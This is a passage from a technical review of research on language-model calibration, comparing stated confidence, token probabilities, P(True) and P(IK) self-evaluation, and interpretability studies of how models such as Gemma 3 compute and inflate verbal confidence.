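Stated confidence had the lower error in 12 of the 15 cases. Asking for four guesses, each with a probability, often reduced the error further, for example to 0.056 for GPT-4 on SciQ. Stated confidence had less of an advantage in sorting right answers from wrong ones, doing better in only eight of the 15 cases. Tian and colleagues measured this by how accuracy changes as a model answers only the questions it is most confident about.

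This is consistent with the evidence that preference training inflates stated confidence, because Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with answer probabilities within the same trained model. Preference training can make both less well calibrated while harming answer probabilities more. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models' sampled answers are often well calibrated. Reinforcement learning, however, moves probability towards the preferred answer, whatever the model's original spread. A model that gave one answer 60% of the time and another 40% may end up giving the first 98% of the time, although that answer is no more likely to be right. Tian and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B's log-probabilities were generally worse calibrated after RLHF.

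If stated confidence reports the model's own uncertainty, the network still estimates whether its answer is right, and the stated figure draws on that estimate even though the answer probabilities no longer show it. Imitation explains the result just as easily. Suppose a model gets 75% of questions right and its samples agree 95% of the time on average, so agreement overstates accuracy by 20 points. If the model has merely learned to write "80%" after every answer, its stated confidence has an ECE of 0.05. This is better calibrated than agreement, but its AUROC is 0.5, meaning it doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

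TruthfulQA looks more likely to separate the two accounts, since people often state misconceptions with assurance. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose markedly less confident phrases on it than on the other two sets, which is evidence against simple copying of that assurance. But questions about popular myths are often easy to recognize, and any reader who recognized one could lower their confidence for that reason. The models were also still very overconfident on these questions.

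### Output patterns that look like imitation

Xiong and colleagues reported that models tend to state their confidence in multiples of five between 80% and 100%, and suggested that the models "might be" imitating people. Their tests included models without RLHF, so preference training is probably not the only cause of this pattern.

The stated figures were also often uninformative. Across eight tasks, AUROC averaged 0.51 for GPT-3 and 0.63 for GPT-4. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step through school mathematics problems, it got 93.6% right and stated 100% for every answer. This gave it an ECE of only 0.064 but an AUROC of 0.5.

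Social context affects the figures too. Ulmer and colleagues put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models in different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. Calibration varied drastically between roles. When the scenario was a citizen addressing a monarch, the models almost always expressed certainty or doubt, while many rarely did in a neutral setting.

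A more recent case study looks at newer models. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each to its author: a male of 17, a female of 28 or a male of 45. The formal, hedged answer came from the 17-year-old, against the usual stereotype. The models stated their confidence in each match from 0 to 100:

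| Model | Mean confidence | Standard deviation | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 67.7 | 7.0 | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.3 | 5.7 | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.4 | 12.6 | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 73.3 | 8.0 | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 84.6 | 7.6 | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 88.0 | 5.2 | +0.02 |

Lee concludes that a stated confidence figure identifies the model that produced it far better than it identifies a correct answer. The table supports this, since its means and spreads imply that differences between models account for about 60% of the variance in stated confidence. Correctness accounts for less than 8% of the variance within any one model. The link between confidence and correctness is strongest in GPT-4o, where higher confidence went with wrong answers.

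But not every model was overconfident. When the models saw the texts without background, Claude Fable 5 matched 94% correctly with an average confidence of 67%, and GPT-5.6 Sol matched 63% correctly with an average confidence of 64%. DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time but stated 88% confidence. GPT-4o's confidence had exceeded its accuracy by 60 percentage points, compared with one point for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. Lee suggests OpenAI may have trained for this smaller gap, though the study cannot confirm it.

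The format of the request also mattered. DeepSeek V4 expressed much more doubt when Lee asked for a probability for each of the three authors. Those answers had an average entropy of 1.11 bits, whereas an average confidence of 88% in one author allows at most 0.65 bits.

The study used one unusual task with three texts, chosen because their style is misleading. Each model gave hundreds of responses, but these were repeated judgments of the same texts, so a single text that a model confidently misreads can make the correlation negative. Lee also had no human raters, so we do not know whether people would make the same match just as confidently. If they would, that would be relevant to the imitation account.

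### What round numbers can and cannot show

A model's use of round numbers is weaker evidence of imitation than it seems. Ulmer and colleagues explain that people treat multiples of five as approximations and use them when they don't know the exact value, whereas "52%" implies precision. A model with a rough estimate of its own accuracy could therefore reasonably write 85% or 90%. Even if it learned to use these values from people, which one it gives can still be informative about its uncertainty.

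Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right and always states its confidence as either 95% or 85%. It gives 95% for 65 answers, of which 60 are right, and 85% for the other 35, of which 10 are right. Both figures are round and fall in the usual range, and the model is overconfident, with an ECE of 0.215. But the right answer has the higher figure in 1,500 of the 2,100 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and the two tie in 550. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 0.85.

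Verbal hedges are also biased but informative, on a smaller scale. In the 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, nine models overused phrases of certainty on multiple-choice questions, but 53% of the answers with such phrases were right, compared with 32% of those with phrases of uncertainty.

A model's habits in stating confidence can also be so strong that its statements carry little information about its uncertainty, and this may be especially true when it gives a number. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in scenarios where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain and 80% when it gave a number. The amount of information also varies with the task. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, GPT-4's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.81 on school mathematics and 0.52 on counting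 objects.

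## Whether models can tell their right answers from their wrong ones

A model's stated confidence figure mixes any judgment the model has made with its habits of expressing confidence. Researchers can avoid many of those habits by showing the model an answer and asking only whether it is right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced this method, called P(True), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They also introduced P(IK), which predicts whether the model will succeed before it answers.

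### Judging a proposed answer

The P(True) prompt listed two options after the model's answer, "(A) True" and "(B) False", and the researchers measured the probability the model gave to each. The models came from the AI company Anthropic and had 800 million to 52 billion parameters, and almost all had only been pretrained.

P(True) is therefore a token probability rather than a statement. Suppose it is 0.55 for one answer and 0.98 for another. If the software always picks the more probable token, the model writes "(A)" both times, and a user who sees only the text cannot tell them apart. A good P(True) score means the network's output probabilities carry information about correctness, but the model may still be unable to put that information into words.

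Kadavath and colleagues tested models on trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics, Python programming and LAMBADA, a task in which the model supplies a missing word in a passage. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers overall. This gap grew with model size.

The probabilities were poorly calibrated when the prompt had no examples from the same task, and typically lay close to 0.5. Adding 20 such examples improved calibration but did much less to separate right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own answers to a question before asking about one of them also helped, though less for long answers such as programs.

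Answers written by smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge. One explanation is that a model's own answers lie close to its boundary between plausible and implausible, which makes them hard to judge. The models also had no explicit way to identify text they had written. The P(True) questions were about the world (for example, whether George Washington was the first president), not about the models themselves.

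### Predicting success before answering

P(IK) stands for the probability that "I know" the answer. For each training question, the researchers sampled 30 answers from the model and graded them. If 20 were right, the question entered the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They added a small extra output to the network, which gives a probability *p* at the last token of the question, and trained the whole network on these labels. The average loss for this question is

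−(2/3) log *p* − (1/3) log(1 − *p*)

This is lowest when *p* is 2/3, the model's own success rate. But in pretraining, the loss on a confidence figure is lowest when the model predicts the figure the writer gave.

A high success rate doesn't always mean that a model knows the answer. A model asked to name a composite (non-prime) number up to 100 would be right about three quarters of the time by picking at random, an example Kadavath and colleagues credit to the researcher Owain Evans.

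The table gives the AUROC and Brier score of the largest model's P(IK) after training on trivia alone and after training on every task except school mathematics. The researchers counted a question as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right.

| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
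| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, P(IK) still separated known from unknown questions on the other tasks, but apart from arithmetic it did so much less well. Calibration often broke down too. On LAMBADA, the model gave low probabilities to nearly every question, and its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by always giving 50%. Wider training helped even on school mathematics, which was new to the model in both cases. (The Brier scores on that task look better than they should, because the model got most of the problems wrong and a low guess was usually safe.)

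P(IK) also changed with the information in the prompt. The model gave itself an 18% chance of naming the state whose rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and a 78% chance when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. It had never trained on questions with articles attached, so it had learned more than a list of familiar topics, though any reader could see that the article contains the answer.

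As with P(True), the model does not put P(IK) into words. Kadavath and colleagues tried training models to write a percentage instead, hoping this would carry over better to new tasks, but dropped the idea when early experiments showed no major gains. They also acknowledged that P(IK) might reflect how hard a question is in general, and partly addressed this concern by comparing two models.

### When a second look is worth it

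Self-evaluation requires another run of the model, so it is useful only if it adds to what the answer probabilities already show. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested this on five open models with one to eight billion parameters. The questions were all multiple-choice and came from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA, the set about popular misconceptions.

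For each question, the software computed the average log-probability per token of each option and took the highest-scoring option as the model's answer. It then asked the same model whether this answer was correct, and computed

P(True) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ℓ_True − ℓ_False))

where ℓ_True and ℓ_False are the network's raw scores for the two words. The table compares the AUROC of P(True) with that of two confidence scores based on the options' probabilities. One uses the average log-probability per token and the other uses the sum. The summed score selects its own answers, so its results are for a somewhat different set of answers.

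| Model | ARC-Challenge: average / sum / P(True) | TruthfulQA: average / sum / P(True) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 / 0.753 / 0.886 | 0.593 / 0.742 / 0.667 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 / 0.693 / 0.765 | 0.611 / 0.634 / 0.548 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 / 0.693 / 0.759 | 0.590 / 0.659 / 0.608 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 / 0.537 / 0.525 | 0.562 / 0.503 / 0.363 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 / 0.533 / 0.463 | 0.614 / 0.578 / 0.494 |

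On ARC-Challenge, P(True) was the best of the three signals for three models. By answering only the questions with the highest P(True), Qwen-7B could have answered 46% of all questions with an error rate of at most 10%, compared with 33% using the summed score and 1% using the average. On TruthfulQA, P(True) was not the best signal for any model, and the summed score, which needs no second run, allowed Qwen-7B to answer far more questions at that error rate than P(True) did. Wording also mattered on TruthfulQA, where Qwen-1.5B's AUROC rose from 0.548 to 0.620 when the prompt described the task as an audit.

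The large gains on ARC-Challenge may partly reflect how the software chose the answers. Qwen-7B got only 60% of the questions right under the averaging rule, and some of the wrong answers may be options it would not have written itself. In those cases, P(True) would be detecting errors caused by the averaging rule rather than by the model.

TinyLlama's score of 0.363 on TruthfulQA is below chance, so P(True) was usually higher for its wrong answers than for its right ones. A model that judged answers by how often people assert them would produce this result on questions about popular misconceptions. But TinyLlama answered only 27% of these questions correctly, so it may be too weak for the test to show much.

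Some evidence suggests that self-evaluation works better in newer commercial models, but it comes from a small trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, an unreviewed preprint in which neither model made more than nine errors. In a second call, each model judged the answers it had already given, and these judgments had an AUROC of 0.92 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.96 for Claude Sonnet 5. Meyer and colleagues call this P(True), but the models wrote a number, so it is stated confidence obtained after the answer. DeepSeek Flash stated 78% on average, while 91% of its answers were right. The later judgment had a lower AUROC than confidence stated alongside the answer for DeepSeek Flash and a higher one for Claude Sonnet 5, but with so few errors neither difference means much.

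### Detecting errors and correcting them

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) studied what a model does after it has judged its answer. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, 75.5% of them correctly, and stated its confidence. The researchers then showed it each answer in a new prompt and asked whether the answer was correct, yes or no. Finally, the model answered the question again.

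Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, about 755 would be right, and Gemma would accept 740 of those along with 167 of the 245 wrong ones. An accepted answer therefore has an 82% chance of being right, not much better than the 75.5% for answers in general. Gemma would reject only 93 answers, but 78 of these would be wrong, so a rejection is strong evidence of an error. Used alone as a confidence score, the yes-or-no verdict has an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.74 for Gemma's stated confidence and 0.76 for its token probabilities.

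The researchers ask whether the verdict draws on anything beyond the signal that produced the answer. They borrow a distinction from neuroscience between first-order systems, in which one signal both selects the answer and sets the confidence in it, and second-order systems, in which a partly separate process evaluates the finished answer. A person uses the second kind when they can't recall a name but recognize that a suggested one is wrong. The researchers argue that a first-order system could never detect its own errors, since the chosen answer always has the highest score. This goes too far, because the most probable answer may still have a probability of only 0.2, which is good reason to doubt it.

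Their data are better evidence. Token probabilities predicted Gemma's verdicts with an AUROC of 0.67, and adding stated confidence raised this to 0.83. Among wrong answers, token probabilities did no better than chance at predicting which ones Gemma would reject (0.48), while stated confidence reached 0.74. So the verdict and the stated confidence share information that token probabilities lack. That information need not be about the model itself. Both judgments come from the same network reading the same question and answer, so a habit such as doubting answers on obscure subjects would also make them agree.

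On its second attempt, Gemma replaced 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of the wrong answers it had accepted. About a third of these replacements were right, and overall accuracy rose to 79.2%. Gemma always wrote the most probable token, so the improvement was not due to luck in sampling. But the final prompt also contained the first answer and a verdict on it, and Kim and Kang's results show that earlier text can change the probabilities of later answers. Neither stated confidence nor the strength of the verdict predicted which replacements would be right (AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.53). A probe on Gemma's activations did slightly better, at 0.61.

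Kumaran and colleagues obtained similar results with Qwen 2.5 7B, and with a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They also gave Gemma wrong answers it had not written. Gemma rejected these more reliably than its own errors, especially when they had nothing to do with the question. This matches what Kadavath and colleagues found with answers from smaller models. The difference doesn't show that Gemma favors its own answers, because the two sets of wrong answers were not the same.

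### Bias towards the model's own answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied how seeing its earlier answer affects a model in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, a version of which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. Gemma 3 12B first chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. It then chose again with its first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". The second prompt also included made-up advice, presented as coming from another model with a given accuracy. The study measured confidence by the rescaled token probability of an option, not by what the model said about its confidence.

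Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its first answer 13% of the time when it could see that answer and 33% when it could not. The comparison is clearest in cases where the advice was blank. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence in it was almost exactly what an ideal reasoner would have had. When the answer was visible, its confidence was too high by 0.21 and it never switched, even though seeing the answer had provided no new information.

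A second task showed that Gemma wasn't simply copying. The model had to pick the even number from a pair, which it could do perfectly. When the researchers replaced its earlier answer with the wrong one, it changed the answer 75% of the time, compared with 9% when they showed its real answer.

Gemma's confidence could also fall too easily. An ideal reasoner that hears an opposing view from a source that is right 70% of the time should switch answers only if its own confidence is below 70%. When its own answer was hidden, Gemma switched more than half the time unless its confidence was above 96%. The threshold was still 77% when the source was right only 50% of the time, although such advice should have no effect.

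Comparing visible and hidden answers does not isolate the effect of authorship, because seeing any answer might raise a model's confidence in it, whoever wrote it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) kept the answer the same and varied only whether it appeared as the model's or the user's. Across three sets of questions and three ways of measuring confidence, six open models gave up to 26% higher confidence to answers presented as their own. Unlike the pretrained models of 2022, these models had a chat format that marks who wrote each message. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced overconfidence and improved calibration by up to 26%. The label doesn't affect whether the answer is right, so the extra confidence is a bias and doesn't reflect extra information about the answer.

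### What above-chance self-evaluation rules out

On thousands of trivia questions, Gemma 3 27B's yes-or-no verdicts and stated confidence both distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC well above 0.5, the level expected by chance. P(True) and P(IK) cannot establish this for stated confidence, because the model does not put either of them into words.

A model could still produce such a result by judging from public cues, such as the topic of a question or an answer of the wrong kind (a person's name in reply to "In which year?"). To try to rule out general difficulty as an explanation for their probe's results, Kumaran and colleagues estimated P(IK) for each question. They found that it did not account for the probe's ability to predict which wrong answers Gemma would change. This is evidence against a judgment based on the question alone, but other readers could also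 judge how well an answer fits its question.

The model may also be internally answering the question again and accepting its first answer whenever the two agree. If the second attempt matched 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, its verdicts would be right exactly as often as Gemma's. Such a model would catch errors that vary between attempts and miss those it makes every time. Kadavath and colleagues found that showing a model five of its answers improved its judgments, which suggests that P(True) does not already include all the information that repeated attempts could provide. This result is consistent with the model making a single internal attempt.

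A second attempt relies on the model's own knowledge, but the model could check a stranger's answer in the same way. It would then be comparing the answer with its knowledge of the world, without using any record of how uncertain it was when it first answered.

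## How a stated confidence is computed inside the network

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested two hypotheses about when a model evaluates its answer, mainly using the company's own Gemma 3 27B. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the model computes its confidence only when the prompt asks for it, by going back to the question and answer. Under the cached retrieval hypothesis, it evaluates the answer as soon as the answer is complete, stores the result, and retrieves it if later asked for its confidence.

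The prompt contained a trivia question, the answer Gemma had given in an earlier run and a line break. Instructions to choose one of ten confidence phrases followed, and the prompt ended with the word "Confidence" and a colon. Gemma had to reply with only a phrase and no reasoning.

The experiments concentrate on two tokens. One is the newline straight after the answer. Tokens cannot draw on later text, so nothing in the newline's activations can be a response to the request for confidence. (The prompt's opening line did mention an answer the model had given before, so the network may have anticipated some sort of review.) The other is the final colon, or reporting position, where the network produces the first word of its rating. The two hypotheses predict different results when researchers interfere with these tokens:

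| Experiment | If computed on request | If formed early and stored |
|---|---|---|
| Steering: add a "high confidence" direction at the newline | Rating stays the same | Rating rises |
| Patching: hide the answer, then restore the newline's original activation | Rating stays low | Rating partly recovers |
| Noising: replace the newline's activation with an average | Rating stays the same | Rating changes |
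| Swapping: insert the newline's activation from another question | No shift towards the other question's rating | Rating shifts towards the other question's rating |
| Blocking: stop the reporting position from reading the question and answer | Rating changes | Rating stays the same |
| Blocking: stop the reporting position from reading the newline | Rating stays the same | Rating changes |

### First-order and second-order confidence

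The experiments also bear on whether the rating is first-order (a readout of the token probabilities that produced the answer) or second-order (a separate evaluation of the finished answer). *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) defines this distinction mathematically.

They consider a person who has to say whether a stimulus is moving left or right. The person's brain receives a noisy signal, X_act, which averages −1 for leftward motion and +1 for rightward motion. The person answers "right" if the signal is above zero. In the first-order model, the same signal determines confidence. If the noise has a variance of 1 and both directions are equally likely, the probability of rightward motion is

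P(right | X_act) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2 X_act))

A signal of 0.5 therefore leads to the answer "right" with 73% confidence. Confidence cannot fall below 50%, because a signal that favored "left" would lead to the answer "left".

In the second-order model, confidence depends on a second signal, X_conf, which is related but not identical to the first. The person estimates their chance of being correct from X_conf and their answer. Suppose they answered "right" but X_conf is −1, and the noise in the two signals is independent. Based on X_conf alone, the chance of rightward motion is 12%. But a person with this much noise answers correctly 84% of the time, so the answer "right" is also evidence of rightward motion. Combining the two gives a confidence of 42%, so the person now thinks they probably made a mistake.

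The calculation would be the same if X_conf belonged to an onlooker. Fleming and Daw introduce the model with one person rating another's choice, and they describe self-evaluation as "computationally equivalent to inferring the performance of another actor". Evidence that a language model has second-order confidence is therefore not evidence of privileged access.

For a language model, a first-order account predicts that token probabilities explain most of the variation in stated confidence. It also predicts that altering the activations at the token just before the answer will change the stated confidence, since those activations determine the probabilities for the answer's first word.

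### Changing the activation after the answer

Kumaran and colleagues found a steering direction by averaging the activations for 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and subtracting the average for 25 that it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the direction reflects differences in confidence rather than correctness. Steering at the newline moved Gemma's ratings up or down, most strongly at layers 21 to 25 of the network's 62. Steering at the reporting position had the strongest effect at layers 30 to 35. This order fits the idea that the network forms an evaluation at the newline and later moves it to the reporting position. As a control, they also steered the token after the newline, which had no effect.

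The patching experiment tested whether the newline's activation could restore confidence without the answer. The researchers took 200 answers with high ratings and replaced the input for each answer token with an average over other answers, which removed the information about what the answer was. Gemma's ratings fell to the lowest phrase. Restoring the newline's original activation at layer 25 alone recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while doing the same at the control token recovered none. If a rating had fallen from 0.95 to 0.05, a 24.3% recovery would bring it back to about 0.27. Restoring the reporting position at late layers brought back nearly all the confidence, but this is not very informative, because the network computes its output directly from that position.

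To test whether the network needs the newline's activation, the researchers noised it by replacing it with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials, which removes whatever was specific to the question. This changed only some of the ratings, and the effect again peaked at layer 25. This suggests that the newline contributes to the rating but is not its only source.

These three experiments don't rule out that the newline stores the answer's content and that later tokens work out the confidence from it. To address this, the researchers ran a swap experiment in which they inserted the newline's activation from one question (the donor) while Gemma was processing another (the recipient). When the donor's rating was low and the recipient's was high, the recipient's rating fell, and in the reverse case it rose. Both shifts were larger than the disruption caused by swapping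 activations between questions with similar ratings, and they peaked at layer 26. Because the recipient's own question and answer stayed in the prompt, this is the best evidence of the four that the newline stores something like a degree of confidence.

An intervention can also change a rating by damaging the network's processing. That is unlikely here, because the same kinds of intervention on the control token changed its activations by a similar amount but did not change the ratings.

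### Tracing the route by blocking attention

When a language model processes a token, it uses attention to draw information from earlier tokens, giving each one a weight. Setting a weight to zero cuts the link between two tokens. For their main test, Kumaran and colleagues used a very short prompt in which Gemma gave its confidence as a digit from 0 to 9. They cut links across 12 layers at a time.

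Stopping the reporting position from reading the newline changed about 21% of the digits, with the largest effect around layers 30 to 36. Stopping it from reading the control token changed about 10%, and stopping it from reading the question and answer had no more effect than that. Stopping the newline from reading the answer changed about 20% of the digits, at layers 22 to 28. This suggests that information passes from the answer to the newline and then, several layers later, to the reporting position.

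With the longer prompt, which had ten phrases, however, cutting the link between the reporting position and the newline had no more effect than the control. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the information travels indirectly, through the instructions, which have more than a hundred tokens. When they cut the link between the newline and every later token, 20% of the ratings changed, which supports this explanation.

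They also stopped every later token from reading any part of the answer, and 70% of the ratings changed. When they let only the newline read the answer, 40% still changed. A good deal of information therefore seems to reach the rating without passing through the newline. Some of it may pass through the instruction tokens, which come after the answer and could partly evaluate it once the request has begun. The experiments count against the strict just-in-time hypothesis, in which the rating is computed entirely at the final colon, but they do not exclude this mixed version. Kumaran and colleagues describe cached retrieval as the dominant route but not the only one. The evidence that the newline contributes is strong, but the size of its contribution is less clear.

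The newline also influenced ratings when Gemma gave a number from 0 to 100 and when it answered mathematics or multiple-choice questions. It had the same influence in Qwen 2.5 7B, although steering had less effect there, and in most tests of the reasoning model Magistral. The researchers did not test rewordings of the prompt or instructions to sound confident or unsure, so it is unknown whether such instructions change the stored evaluation or only how the model expresses it.

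### What the stored state adds to token probability

Kumaran and colleagues next tested how well token probabilities predicted Gemma's ratings. They used six measures based on the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens: the average, the lowest, the highest, the variance, and the values for the first and last token. Together, these explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and the lowest value alone did as well as all six. Adding the newline's activations raised the figure to 48%.

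Results at the token before the answer are further evidence against a first-order account. Steering, patching and noising that token's activations had no effect on the rating. A probe on the same activations explained about 20% of the variance in confidence, compared with about 75% for a probe on the newline. (These probes used different settings from those behind the 38% figure, so the percentages are not directly comparable.) The network therefore has some information about confidence before the answer begins, but the rating does not seem to depend on it much.

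Kumaran and colleagues may be too generous in viewing the rating as a richer evaluation than token probabilities. The 38% is a share of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, not in whether its answers are correct. Anything that consistently shifts the rating adds to this share, including a bias such as sounding sure about famous people. If the additional information were mostly about correctness, one might expect stated confidence to predict correctness better than the average log-probability does, but in this experiment its AUROC was lower (0.71 versus 0.75).

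The 38% figure also comes from layer 40, well after the layers where interventions at the newline had the most effect. It measures what a probe can decode at that layer, which may differ from what the network uses.

The stored evaluation also depends on more than the question and answer. Gemma rated the same answers twice, once with the confidence instructions at the start of the prompt and once with them after the answer. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.63, so they shared only about 40% of their variance.

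Still, the newline's activation has a role beyond confidence ratings. Kumaran and colleagues trained a probe on it to predict whether Gemma would accept or reject its own answer, using the activation from before the prompt asked for a verdict. Among wrong answers, the probe predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.72 for the best combination of Gemma's outputs, including its stated confidence and token probabilities. When the researchers hid the answer, restoring the newline's activation brought back some of Gemma's ability to detect errors. A habit of using particular words would not easily explain why the same activation contributes to both confidence ratings and yes-or-no verdicts.

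### Components that inflate the number

A network can evaluate an answer and still state a confidence that is much too high. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network that cause this. They had two small instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, answer factual questions and then state their confidence from 0 to 99.

To measure how strongly the model favoured high confidence figures, the researchers took the average logit (the network's raw score for a token) for six high numbers, such as 85 and 90, and subtracted the average for six low ones. They compared this difference between two versions of each prompt, one with the model's wrong answer and one with the correct answer. For the main analysis, they kept only questions where the difference was much larger with the wrong answer.

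The researchers used gradients to estimate how much each connection in the network contributed to the gap between high and low confidence figures. About 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, were enough to reproduce at least 70% of the effect in most settings. Removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the gap. The most important components were in the middle and late layers and were largely the same across question sets.

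It might seem that these components detect whether an answer is correct. Zhao and colleagues checked this in Qwen2.5-3B by trying other substitutes. One question asked for the occupation of Henry Feilden, and the model had answered "architect". The last column gives the average change in the gap over many questions:

| Substitute | Example | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | "politician" | −8.50 |
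| Correct answer in other words | "political leader" | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | "priest" | −7.71 |
| Unrelated answer of similar length | "board game" | −8.68 |

All four substitutes lowered confidence by about the same amount. These components therefore seem to respond to whether the model gave the answer, not to whether the answer is true. This would happen if the network compared the answer in the prompt with the one it would give now, and lowered the confidence whenever they differed.

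Zhao and colleagues' choice of questions limits this conclusion. They set aside the questions where the correct answer had raised confidence, and when they ran the same search on these excluded questions, the ten most important components were entirely different. So the models have components that favor high confidence when the answer is right, and the insensitivity to correctness applies to the components that inflate confidence.

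Zhao and colleagues also compared the components that inflate confidence with those that retrieve the answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, the two lists of ten shared only three components. They see this as a sign that stated confidence doesn't reflect the model's factual knowledge. But a second-order account also predicts that evaluating an answer and producing it use partly different machinery, so the low overlap isn't necessarily a fault.

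Finally, they weakened the ten most important components while the models stated their confidence. On a set of questions about famous and obscure subjects, this reduced Llama's calibration error (ECE) from 0.570 to 0.020. Replacing the components' activations with an average reduced it to 0.018, with a Brier score of 0.161. However, a model that was right 20% of the time and stated 20% after every answer would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16. Llama may therefore have become less confident overall without getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A standard statistical correction, which rescales the stated figures without changing their order, achieved an ECE of 0.008. The intervention is good evidence that these components raise stated confidence, but weaker evidence that they mask a more accurate internal judgment.

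### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that models contain a more accurate estimate of their chances of success than the confidence they state. They studied Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with seven or eight billion parameters. One probe used activations from a prompt that asked only for the solution to predict how often a model would solve a problem in 50 attempts. In Qwen2.5-7B, its predictions correlated at 0.80 with the actual success rate. Another probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem.

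Each probe has a direction in the space of activations. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. The cosine between these two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the network represents its chance of being right largely separately from the confidence it expresses.

The two quantities can be related even if the cosine between their probe directions is near zero. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, both higher for easy questions. If one probe reads only the first number and the other reads only the second, their directions are perpendicular, yet their readings rise and fall together. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity and found them about as far apart as random sets. This makes a shared direction less likely, but the readings could still be correlated.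 The two probes were also trained on activations from different prompts. A more direct test would apply both probes to the same activations and measure how closely their readings agree.

Miao and Ungar also compared a direction separating high from low stated confidence with one separating high from low accuracy. The cosine between them reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem. Miao and Ungar call this reasoning contamination and attribute it to interference between solving a problem and judging one's chances. However, the prompt for both tasks asked for the confidence figure before the solution, so the written reasoning cannot have affected the figure. Any interference must come from the instruction to solve the problem or from processing that the model does not write out.

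Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to correct the models' stated confidence. For each problem, they steered the model until its stated confidence roughly matched the probe's estimate. On competition mathematics, this reduced the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. The result shows that steering can control stated confidence. It does not show that the model could use the same information unaided, because the estimate comes from a probe that researchers trained on graded attempts. The probe also makes its estimate before the model answers, when only the problem is available, so it might be detecting difficulty that any competent reader would notice.

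### Hedges, abstention and numbers

How a model expresses its confidence also affects how much of the internal signal its answer reflects. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* studied Qwen3-4B with stories in which, for instance, a pencil is in one of three boxes and the text rules out only one of them. When asked whether the pencil is in a particular box, the model should say that it might be, decline to answer or give a low confidence score. It failed to do this most often when it had to give a score.

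The researchers analyzed the model with transcoders, which re-express part of a network's computation as many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that were more active in certain or uncertain cases and that also pushed the next word towards "is" or "might". Certainty was the model's default, supported by features active in both kinds of case rather than by a dedicated group, and a small group of features could override it and produce a hedge. When the researchers suppressed the 20 main uncertainty features, the share of correct hedges in cases the model had previously got right fell from 99% to zero. Suppressing the 20 main certainty features had no effect on certain answers.

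They then made the uncertainty features stronger in cases where the model had wrongly expressed certainty:

| Form of the answer | Errors before | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Words such as "might" | 34 | 32 |
| "I don't know" | 82 | 30 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 241 | 1 |

The same features could change the model's hedging but hardly moved its scores, because the model was already giving "5" an average probability of 95% in the cases it got wrong. A model might therefore have an internal signal of uncertainty that shows up in its choice of words but not in its confidence score.

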